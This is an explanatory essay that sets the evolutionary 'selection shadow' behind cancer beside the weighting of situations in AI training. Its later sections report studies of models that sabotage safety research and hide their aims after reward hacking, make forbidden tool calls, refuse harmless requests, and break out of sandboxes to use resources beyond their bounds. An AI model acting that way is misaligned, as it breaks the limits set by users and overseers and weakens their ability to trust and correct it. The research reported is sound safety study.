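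According to figures that Hochberg and Noble cite, cancer caused 16 of 1,276 Tsimane deaths with a known cause, or 1.3 per cent. Among people aged 60 or over, it caused 7 of 90, or 7.8 per cent. With so few deaths, the true share among older people could plausibly be from 4 to 15 per cent. This range overlaps with the 11 to 25 per cent of deaths that cancer causes in human populations today. Most of the contrast between the Tsimane and richer populations disappears when the comparison is limited to people who reached old age, as the model would predict.

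A share of deaths is also a poor measure of risk, because it depends on how many people die of other things. If Tsimane over 60 died at twice the rate of Americans of the same age, a cancer share of 8 per cent among the Tsimane would mean the same yearly risk of dying of cancer as a share of 16 per cent among Americans. The diagnoses are also a problem, because many Tsimane villages are far from a hospital and a tumour deep in the body is easily mistaken for an infection or old age.

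The evidence from the Hiwi, hunter-gatherers on the plains of Venezuela, is weaker still. Hochberg and Noble report that "other organic/pathological" causes, which include cancer, accounted for 4 of 86 adult deaths before the group's first peaceful contact with outsiders in 1960 and 26 of 69 afterwards. That would be a rise from 5 to 38 per cent.

These figures appear to come from misreading percentages as numbers of deaths. Hill and colleagues, who collected the data, give the percentages for each age group and sex. The 4 is 4 per cent of about two dozen people, or one death. After contact, the percentages are 5 for younger men, 13 for older men and 8 for older women, which add up to 26 but represent only five deaths. The comparison should therefore be between 1 death in 86 and 5 in 69, or about 1 and 7 per cent, and this difference could be due to chance.

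It is also unknown how many of those six deaths were due to cancer, because the category includes heart problems, liver problems and unexplained swellings as well. Hill and colleagues inferred causes from the symptoms relatives described, and the relatives knew of no cause for 17 per cent of all reported deaths. Deaths attributed to old age may have included undetected cancers.

The Hiwi data are more useful for the other half of the model, deaths from other causes. Before contact, warfare and homicide caused 36 per cent of adult deaths, and about 2.3 per cent of adults died each year, roughly twice the rate in the hunter-gatherer groups that researchers usually cite. A ten-year-old had only a 51 per cent chance of reaching 40. Hill and colleagues suggest that the Hiwi may represent prehistoric conditions better than the more peaceful groups do. If so, even fewer of our ancestors reached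 the ages at which cancer is common, and their lifetime cancer risk at modern incidence rates would have been below 13 per cent.

Some traditional populations had high rates of particular cancers. The Inuit, for example, have long had high rates of cancer of the upper throat, apparently linked to infection. Many other cancers have become more common among them since their way of life changed.

### Rising cancer before 50

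If people get more cancer than their parents did at the same age, neither longer lives nor the selection shadow can be the reason. A 40-year-old has had 40 years to collect mutations, whatever the population's life expectancy, and inherited defences hardly change in one generation. Dujon, Ujvari and colleagues (2024), in *The complex effects of modern oncogenic environments*, predict that animals will have higher cancer rates before or during their reproductive years if their environment promotes cancer more than their ancestral one did. Cancer rates in people under 50 are a test of that prediction.

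Meredith Shiels and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute reported in 2025 that 14 of 33 cancer types became more common between 2010 and 2019 in at least one age group under 50. Breast, colorectal, kidney and uterine cancers made up most of the extra cases. Other types became less common, and the rate for all cancers together did not rise. The declines are consistent with environmental influence, since a fall in smoking or infections can lower the rate as quickly as a new exposure can raise it.

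Better detection may explain part of the increase. In 2025, Vishal Patel, Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch examined the eight cancers that were rising fastest among Americans under 50. Diagnoses had roughly doubled since 1992, but deaths from the eight combined had barely changed. Deaths rose only for colorectal and endometrial cancer. Better treatment could have kept deaths flat despite a real increase in cancer, but doctors also now find many small tumours, especially in the thyroid and kidney, that would never have caused harm.

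Colorectal cancer is the strongest case for new exposures. Rebecca Siegel and colleagues found in 2017 that Americans born around 1990 had about twice the risk of colon cancer and four times the risk of rectal cancer as people born around 1950 had at the same age. Risk that changes with year of birth suggests an exposure early in life that became more common with each generation. Obesity, diet and lack of exercise probably contribute, but many young patients are lean and active.

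Colibactin, a toxin made by some strains of the common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, is a more specific candidate. It binds to both strands of the DNA in nearby cells, and faulty repair leaves a recognisable pattern of mutations. Marcos Díaz-Gay and colleagues sequenced 981 colorectal cancers from 11 countries and reported in 2025 that this pattern was 3.3 times as common in patients diagnosed before 40 as in those diagnosed after 70. The mutations had occurred early in the tumours' development, probably during childhood in many cases. Some had disabled *APC*, the gene whose loss starts most colorectal cancers. Tumours from countries with more colorectal cancer also tended to have more of these mutations.

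The age difference alone does not show that colibactin caused the rise. Someone who gains one of the necessary mutations at 5 will tend to get cancer younger than someone who gains it at 35. Tumours with the colibactin pattern would therefore be more common among young patients than older ones even if exposure had never changed. Colibactin could explain the rise only if it had reached more children, or reached them in larger amounts, in recent decades. Tumours stored from young patients of the 1960s and 1970s could settle this if their DNA is well enough preserved.

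If exposure did increase, the reason is unknown. The bacteria are not new, and many healthy people carry strains that make colibactin. Antibiotics, diet and the way babies are born and fed all affect which bacteria settle in the gut, but nobody has shown that any of these made colibactin more common. Many early-onset colorectal cancers lack colibactin's mutation pattern, and a toxin made in the gut is unlikely to explain the rise in endometrial cancer.

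## What do natural selection and machine training have in common here?

Natural selection did little to protect old people from cancer because few offspring were at stake, and it did nothing to prepare the body for chemicals that our ancestors never encountered. Some failures of an AI model likewise have little effect on the result of its training, and others have none. The mathematics is also similar, since both processes add up failures using weights made up of similar factors.

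### Two weighted sums

Training reduces the average loss, Σ p(x) · ℓ(x), which weights the loss in each situation by how often that situation occurs in training. A mistake in a situation that makes up 1 per cent of training therefore counts 10,000 times as much as an equally bad mistake in one that makes up one part in a million.

Natural selection weights a death at age a by Hamilton's F(a), the share of a newborn's expected reproduction that comes after that age. F(a) is the product of three factors:

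F(a) = e^(−ra) · l(a) · v(a).

The first two are the discount for population growth and the chance of surviving to age a. Fisher called the third, v(a), reproductive value. It is the number of offspring that someone of age a can still expect, with later births discounted for population growth.

Reinforcement learning has a similar formula for tasks with many steps. Engineers call one attempt at a task an episode. Suppose that a model has a small chance of making a mistake at step t that forfeits all later reward. By the policy gradient theorem, which *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) describes as the foundation of a whole family of training methods, the expected loss of reward is proportional to

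γ^t · P(t) · Q(t).

P(t) is the probability that an episode reaches step t, and Q(t) is the expected remaining reward if it does. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The terms of the two formulas match as follows.

| Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Chance of surviving to age a, l(a) | Chance that an episode reaches step t, P(t) |
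| Births | Rewards |
| Births still to come, v(a) | Reward still to come, Q(t) |
| Discount for population growth, e^(−ra) | Discount factor, γ^t |
| Ages after the last birth | Steps beyond the longest training episode |

*Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, treats reproductive value as a sum of this kind. Births are the reward, and the discount rate is the population's growth rate plus its death rate. These two rates affect v(a) only through their sum. If 5 per cent of people die each year and the population grows by 2 per cent, future births lose value as quickly as they would in a static population where 7 per cent die each year. Similarly, a discount factor of 0.98 has the same effect on training as a 2 per cent chance at every step that the episode will end.

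Reproductive value can also depend on more than age. *A model of the effect of uncertainty* (2014), on the development of roundworm larvae, averages over all worms that have the same information about their surroundings. Expected reward in reinforcement learning also depends on the whole situation, not just the number of steps taken.

The discount factor is the weakest of these matches. Most modern methods leave γ^t out of the weight on each step because training is more stable without it, according to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*. They therefore give late steps more weight than the theorem does.

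### Earlier comparisons of evolution and learning

Several researchers have described evolution and machine learning in the same mathematical terms. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and gradient descent, the method that shifts a model's parameters in small steps, as one equation:

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

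The force is the improvement in performance that a small change in a trait or parameter would bring. The metric determines how far a given force moves the system. In evolution, the metric is the variation in the population, so even strong selection does not change a trait if individuals do not differ in it. Frank presents the equation as a way of describing change, not as an empirical hypothesis. The equation does not imply that evolved and trained systems fail in the same places.

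Two other papers deal directly with new conditions. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) compares a population too closely adapted to past environments with a program that has memorised its training examples. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) treats a species' past environments as its training data and new environments as the test. Neither paper deals with the decline of selection with age.

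Other papers use different parts of evolutionary theory. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies a model of selection to copies of an AI agent, but it assumes that every situation has some chance of arising, so it excludes situations that never arise in training. *Death in Genetic Algorithms* (2021) proposes adding theories of ageing, including antagonistic pleiotropy, to programs that solve problems by breeding candidate solutions. It does not cover neural network training.

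No published work appears to state outright that safety training has a selection shadow. The matching of terms in the table is constructed from two separate literatures. The algebra supports the matching, but nobody seems to have designed an experiment to test it.

### How rare can a situation be before training misses it?

The average loss weights each situation by its exact probability, but a real training run contains a limited number of episodes. If a developer draws 10,000 episodes at random, a situation with probability p appears about 10,000 × p times, and the probability that it never appears is (1 − p)^10,000. The last column of the table assumes that situations are as common in use as in the source the training episodes are drawn from.

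| Probability per episode | Expected appearances in 10,000 training episodes | Chance that it never appears in them | Expected appearances in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Almost zero | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 100 |

Training offers about 100 chances to correct a mistake in the 1 per cent situation. The one-in-a-million situation is almost certainly absent from training, yet users would run into it about 100 times. The developer would need about 3 million random episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. Developers can also add rare situations to the training deliberately, but only those they think of.

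Evolution has had far more trials, but it does little better with situations this rare. If 10,000 people lived in each of 10,000 generations, about 100 of them would have met a one-in-a-million danger in youth. Suppose the danger kills everyone who meets it while carrying a certain gene variant, and nobody else. The selection coefficient against the variant is then 0.000001. In a population of that size, this is a fiftieth of the level at which selection outweighs drift, so whether the variant spread would depend on chance.

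Where training has no examples, the model's behaviour depends on its inductive bias. *How to Shift Bias* points out that the training data alone do not generally determine a single rule, so every learning program needs some bias. Frank describes the same problem in biology, where two versions of a gene network may produce identical results in every past environment but different results in a new one. If past environments varied mainly in one respect, selection will have tuned the network's response to that kind of change and left its responses to other changes poorly tuned.

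Kouvaris and colleagues used computer simulations to study how bias affects evolution. They selected artificial gene networks for three patterns from a family of 16, then tested whether the networks could produce other patterns from the family. Programmers often help a model generalise by adding noise to its training or penalising unnecessary connections. The evolutionary equivalents of both techniques also helped the simulated networks generalise.

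### When the reward comes at the end

Hamilton's F(a) stays constant until reproduction begins, then falls each year by the discounted number of births in that year. Similarly, the weight on a mistake in training declines only as the model receives its reward.

Many tasks for language models give no reward until the end. A model may take 200 steps to write a program before the scorer runs the tests. An error that makes the program fail reduces the reward by the same amount whether it occurs at step 10 or step 190. Pacific salmon, which breed once and then die, are a close animal counterpart. Selection on their survival stays at full strength until they breed, at whatever age that happens.

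A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), treats early and late errors alike. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group average. As *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) explains, the program then gives the same credit or blame to every token (a word or word fragment) in the answer. An error in the last sentence makes the whole answer less likely in future, including the parts that were right.

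GRPO gives too little weight to long answers as a whole. Its formula, set out in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), divides the adjustment for each answer by the answer's length, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer with the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that this favours long wrong answers, because the penalty per token is smaller. In the first paper's experiments, a small model trained with GRPO tended to give longer answers when it was wrong, although harder questions could also explain this.

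Developers have tried to remove this bias. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a revised method, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length. Another, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group's answers. The balance between correct and incorrect answers then depends on their average lengths, which *Balanced Aggregation* identifies as a different bias. Neither the original bias nor these changes produce a shadow over late steps in particular, because the first token of a long answer gets the same weight as the last.

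However, training episodes have a maximum length. P(t) is zero beyond it, so the shadow begins there rather than late in the episode. If every episode runs to a 500-step limit and the reward comes at the end, a fault that ruins the task at step 499 has full weight, while one that would ruin it at step 501 has none.

If tasks vary in length, the weight on later steps falls in stages before the cut-off. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of episodes finish within 50 steps, 9 per cent take 51 to 200 steps and 1 per cent take 201 to 500. If every episode would otherwise succeed and earn the same reward, a fault that always occurs at step 51 reduces the total reward by 10 per cent. One that always occurs at step 201 reduces it by 1 per cent, and one at step 501 has no effect. Late faults matter less because few tasks last long enough to reach them. Within a long task, an error at the end still loses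 as much reward as one at the start.

Beyond the cut-off, the model keeps what it learned at earlier steps, just as the animals Brown and Aktipis describe keep their defences after they stop breeding.

### Training that makes untrained behaviour worse

Training can change a model's behaviour even in situations with a weight of zero. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models in which training drastically changed behaviour in such situations.

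They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question carried one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions under the two labels were identical. The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the character's name. After training on 1,500 examples, the model responded as each character about half the time.
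2. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, with a reward for correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy under label B fell from 40 per cent to zero.

The model could still answer the same questions under label A about as well as the original Gemma model, so it had not lost the ability to answer. When the researchers trained it on label B instead, Bob took over and accuracy under label A fell to zero.

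This result resembles antagonistic pleiotropy more than mutation accumulation. If training had merely neglected label B, accuracy under that label should have stayed near 40 per cent. It fell because training favoured the Alice behaviour for its success under label A, and that behaviour included refusing under label B.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised case in which training changes only the share w of each behaviour in the mixture. Let r be the average reward that a behaviour earns on the training tasks, and R the average over the whole mixture. Under one form of gradient training, the share changes at the rate

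dw/dt = w · (r − R).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing types in a population. A behaviour that earns more reward than average spreads, and one that earns less declines. Ordinary gradient training follows a distorted version of it, but also eliminates every behaviour that earns less than the best. Neither version includes rewards outside the training tasks. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes reinforcement learning as selection among patterns inside a model according to the behaviour they cause, and the mechanism here is a special case of that.

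Accuracy under the untrained label also fell to zero in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, training on reading comprehension reduced accuracy on science questions from 36.5 per cent to zero. They also replaced the names with languages, so that one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training on label B made the model reason mostly in Chinese under both labels, and accuracy under label A fell from 55 to 11 per cent.

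Two larger experiments imitate problems that developers might face. The first represents training that covers only some kinds of task. It has six labels, A to F, and 20 characters, each of which answers under three labels and refuses under the other three. After reinforcement learning on A, D and F, the model adopted the one character that answers under all three. Its accuracy rose to about 60 per cent under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

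The second concerns changes over time and uses the years 2024 to 2027 as labels. Each of three characters answers questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. At first, the model mostly used the 2024 character. After training on questions from 2025, it used the 2025 character 81 per cent of the time, and after further training on 2026 it used the 2026 character 96 per cent of the time. Accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout. In this case, each round of training fixed failures only for the year it covered, so regularly retraining a model on recent tasks may not prevent failures on later ones.

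All of these set-ups are highly artificial. The researchers deliberately trained the models to refuse, and in most cases marked the boundary between tasks with an explicit label. The failure in 2027 was inevitable because none of the three characters ever answered questions from that year. Barzdukas and colleagues offer their examples as proof that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere in a structured way, but they do not expect natural failures to look much like them. They were concerned that a future model might behave well in training to avoid modification and then pursue other aims, though the models in their experiments did not need to plan anything.

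A more important limitation is that no character answered under every label, so training could only select between behaviours that each failed somewhere. An ordinary model probably has some general tendency to answer questions, which would earn as much reward under label A as Alice does. Suppose this general character starts with a 60 per cent share and Alice and Bob with 20 per cent each. Under the replicator equation, Bob disappears and the other two keep their ratio of three to one, so the model ends up as the general character 75 per cent of the time and as Alice 25 per cent. Further reward under label A would not eliminate Alice. Ordinary gradient training would shift the ratio towards whichever of the two was more common at the start, so it would favour Alice if she had started with the larger share.

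## Does safe behaviour lapse in tasks that safety training did not cover?

Barzdukas and colleagues designed their models to fail, but developers of commercial models want safe behaviour to carry over to every task, including tasks that nobody thought of during training. These unforeseen tasks are the counterpart of new carcinogens. The evidence on how models handle such tasks comes partly from released models and partly from models that researchers altered to study the question.

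### Abilities that reach further than safety training

In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave a general reason to expect lapses, which they called mismatched generalisation. A model gains its abilities from the enormous variety of text used in pretraining, but its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower collection. It may therefore be able to carry out unusual requests that safety training did not teach it to refuse.

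Published figures for the assistant Tülu 3 show how much less data fine-tuning uses than pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of examples that Tülu 3 learned to imitate at 940,000. Even at 1,000 tokens each, these examples would amount to about 1/16,000 of the pretraining data, and only some of them concern safety.

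A lapse of this kind requires an ability as well as a gap in safety training. An unusual request does little harm if the model cannot understand it, just as benzo[a]pyrene does little harm until the body activates it. Wei and colleagues found that some requests caused failures in GPT-4 but not in the weaker GPT-3.5, which could not understand them. They concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, because safety training would have to cover every new ability. Their argument does not depend on the particular models they tested, which are long obsolete.

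The argument also doesn't establish how common the lapses are, because safety training generalises too. Researchers can test how far it generalises by comparing a setting that it covers well with one that it covers poorly. Chat and agentic tasks are the obvious pair, since developers did most early safety training on conversations.

### The same request in chat and in an agentic task

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave the same harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, in two settings. In chat, the model saw only its default instructions and the request. In the agentic setting, the request came with a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and a list of available tools. The model refused 58 per cent of the requests in chat and 3 per cent as an agent.

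To find the cause, Pan and colleagues examined the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had found that a model's activity shifts in a consistent direction when it receives a request it tends to refuse, so a request's position along that direction gives a refusal score. Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests and had another model rewrite each one as a harmless request about the same subject. They used 70 per cent of the pairs to find the direction in chat and the rest to test it.

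The table shows how well the score separated the two kinds of request in three small models. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, lengthened to match the agentic input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
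| Agent's role and tool instructions, without the tool list | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Full agentic input | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full input, with the tool list in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full input, with nonsense words in the tool list | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool list caused most of the loss of separation, and the extra length explains little of it. Developers normally describe tools in a structured format with brackets, field names and data types. When Pan and colleagues wrote the same information as plain text, most of the separation returned. Little or none returned when they kept the format but replaced the words with nonsense.

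Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use repeatedly pairs this format with taking action, so the format becomes a cue to act. If they are right, these models had seen many agentic tasks in training, but too few in which the right response was to refuse. The weakness would then be a side effect of training for ability, which would make it more like antagonistic pleiotropy than the effect of a new carcinogen.

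The Llama model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones to a fair degree. When the researchers derived the refusal direction from agentic inputs instead of chat, the separation was 0.834. They also built a safeguard that judges each request with the tools described in plain text, and lets the model act in the usual format only if the request passes. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8 to 70.6 per cent.

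The drop of 55 percentage points is weak evidence about today's best models, because Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and refused little more than half of the harmful requests even in chat. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They placed each model in a simulated workplace and asked it for data that the rules put off limits. All six sometimes refused in words but still made the forbidden tool call. Even when the models were instructed to check that each call was authorised, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs, just under 5 per cent.

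Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's text only after its tool calls had finished, so the count includes any model that fetched the records, saw what they were and then declined to pass them on. Such a model would still have opened records it had no right to open. Most of the requests were also worded to overcome refusals, so 5 per cent is not a rate for ordinary use.

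The models' behaviour depended heavily on their general instructions. Switching from cautious to eager instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by up to 21 percentage points in the steadiest model and 57 in the least steady. A safety property that holds in every situation would not vary so much with the wording.

### When safety training consists of chats

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment that most directly tests whether safety training on chats protects a model in agentic tasks. They first produced a badly behaved model and then tried to correct it:

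1. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by adding specially written documents to its training or by describing the tricks in its instructions.
2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because it was possible to cheat on them. The model learned to pass the automatic tests without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking.
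3. They tested the model in situations that had nothing to do with passing programming tests.
4. They gave it ordinary safety training, with human feedback on chat-like prompts, and tested it again.

The model's reward hacking generalised to much worse behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When researchers simply asked the model about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. When it worked as a programming agent on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of runs. It also cooperated with people who had malicious aims.

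After the safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment and found that more varied safety training prevented it.

Reward hacking produced the bad behaviour in agentic tasks, and safety training left it in place, much as weak selection leaves a harmful variant in a population. In the experiments of Barzdukas and colleagues, however, training under one label made behaviour under the other much worse. The two problems need different remedies. Developers can fix gaps in safety training by adding the missing tasks, but a harmful side effect may return whenever they train the ability that causes it.

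MacDiarmid and colleagues partly built their model to fail, by supplying the tricks and picking tasks that were vulnerable to them. Their experiment therefore shows that safety training on chats can leave a gap, but not how many released models have one. The set-up is still much closer to real development than one with artificial labels, because the tasks came from actual training and nobody rewarded the model for sabotage or for hiding its aims.

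A similar effect can follow from training on flawed code alone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code for users who asked for it as teaching material. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but misaligned answers to some of the questions became common when they were placed in a classroom setting like that of the training data. GPT-4o with the same training gave almost no misaligned answers in either case, so the effect does not appear in every model.

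Anthropic now considers this kind of failure separately when it assesses its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from undiscovered severe context-dependent misalignment is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

### Is safety harder to transfer than ability?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that training on more agentic safety examples may not be enough to make agents behave safely in new tasks. In their view, how to do a task safely depends on its details in a more complicated way than how to do it most directly, so examples from some tasks are a worse guide to doing other tasks safely than to simply doing them.

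They prove a version of this claim for a simple machine whose state x changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + D·w(t).

Here u is the action the controller takes and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, which penalises departures from the desired state and large actions. The matrix Q defines the task by setting how much each kind of departure matters. For every Q, control theory gives two rules for choosing u. The ordinary rule is best if disturbances are random and average zero, and the safe rule is best if they are as harmful as a fixed budget allows.

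The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that a rule can change for each unit of change in the task. If a learner knows the right rule for one task and meets another at distance d from it, the right rule there may differ by up to L·d. The larger L is, the less the known task tells the learner about the new one. Under certain technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

L(safe) ≥ c · L(ordinary), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

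The double bars measure the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how A, B and R are aligned. If the state is a single number, α is 1, and if B and R are also 1, then c = 1/(6A) for positive A. With A = 0.01, the safe rule must be at least about 17 times as sensitive to the task as the ordinary one. With A = 0.25, c is only 0.67, so the theorem does not show that the safe rule is more sensitive. In simulations, the safe rule was consistently more sensitive, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

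The ratios are very large partly because the ordinary problem is so easy. When A is small, the machine settles almost by itself, and the best ordinary rule hardly depends on the task. With B and R equal to 1, L(ordinary) is at most 6A, which is 0.06 in the first example.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated four-rotor drone to a chosen position. The unsafe teacher ignored all hazards. One safe teacher avoided forbidden zones, and another was prepared for the worst pushes from a force of limited strength.

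In the other experiment, Llama 3.2 1B learned from GPT-5.2 how to manage customer records in a simulated web browser, with tasks such as creating an account. The safe teacher's instructions included notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The next table shows how far each student's actions were from its teacher's on training tasks and on new ones. The error scales of the two experiments are not comparable.

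| Experiment | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On trained tasks, students imitated the safe teachers about as well as the unsafe ones, given the variation between trials. On new customer-record tasks, the students' error rose by 7 per cent with the unsafe teacher and 57 per cent with the safe one. The quadcopter students did badly on new targets with either kind of teacher, but their errors were six to eight times as large with the safe teachers.

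This result is more worrying than those from deliberately corrupted models because these students were not designed to fail. However, the error counts any difference from the teacher's action, so it does not measure how often the students did something dangerous. The language model student also seems to have had a harder job than its teacher, GPT-5.2, which had the safety rules in its instructions. The student saw only the task, the web pages and the earlier commands, and had to work out the rules from examples. A larger model that is told the rules might apply them to new tasks much better.

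The experiments also cover only imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the consequences of its own actions, including mistakes that a careful teacher would never make. The mathematical result applies to one family of controllers and one kind of safety. It gives a reason why safety could be harder to transfer, but does not prove that this is true of language models generally.

### Accidental features of the training data

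Safety training can also fail by teaching the model the wrong lesson. Developers build the later stages of training from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and examples in the same dataset often share unintended features. A model can learn to use these features to decide when a behaviour is appropriate, a problem Murray and colleagues call "chunky post-training".

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Financial vocabulary apparently led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse an ordinary programming request about vouchers and invoices and to warn that it was probably illegal.

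Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that repeatedly generated prompts, scored the responses and concentrated on the features that produced the worst results. When the search looked for unjustified refusals, all 75 of the final responses from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a small version of Grok 4.1 were failures. The figure was 13 per cent for Gemini 3 and 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was trying to find failures, these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. But the failures did not depend on exact wording, since typical failure rates were still in the tens of per cent when the researchers rephrased the prompts and ran each version 100 times.

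The causes of these errors are hard to establish in commercial models, because their training data are secret. Tülu 3's data are public, so Murray and colleagues could trace its mistakes to particular training examples. About 250 examples corrected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It made this mistake less often when the researchers retrained it without those examples, or when they added similar questions with true claims.

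Only about one example in 3,800 was of this kind. Training gives little weight to rare situations, but the weight of an example matters mainly relative to others that train the model to respond differently. Few other examples asked who invented something, so 250 were enough to determine the response. Similarly, 220 examples about Tülu 3's own identity led it to claim that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. A small amount of safety training may therefore have a large effect in a situation where the rest of the data does little to determine the response, and very little effect where much more data teaches the model to act.

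Later training doesn't necessarily remove such habits. Many of Tülu 3's mathematics training examples combined a particular notation with calls to a calculation program that the finished model could not use. When Murray and colleagues added the notation to other problems, the model pretended to run the program 50 per cent more often and got more answers wrong. The habit survived reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

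Most of the safety errors in the study were unnecessary refusals. Murray and colleagues did not test whether models also accept harmful requests when a familiar cue is missing, but the same mechanism could produce both errors. A model that has learned to refuse in response to certain words or a certain layout will refuse some harmless requests that have them and accept some harmful ones that lack them. The effect of the tool format on Llama 3.1 looks like an example of the second error.

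### Chat and agentic safety in the models of late 2026

Anthropic's reports on its recent models do not show the gap between chat and agentic refusals narrowing steadily. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model released on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but as an agent it refused malicious requests about as often as they did.

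Three weeks later, the company released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model gave harmful responses to single requests slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 5. In agentic tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also gave the most help with legitimate security work, which suggests that training had made it more willing to help with security tasks, whether legitimate or malicious.

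Neither card measures the gap directly. The chat and agentic tests use different requests, so the difference between their refusal rates would reflect both the setting and the requests. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by using identical requests, and a similar test on current models would show much more clearly whether the gap is closing.

Another safety property, staying within authorised limits, has improved rapidly. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used outside files or credentials in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes a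 second Anthropic evaluation, Siren, which used routine tasks with tempting resources that were out of bounds.

| Model | Used resources from outside the sandbox | Misused resources in Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the first rate fell by more than 90% in about five months. Anthropic had a strong reason to work on this behaviour after *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The drop shows that developers can greatly reduce a known failure, but the improvement may not extend to tasks that resemble neither the incidents nor the tests.

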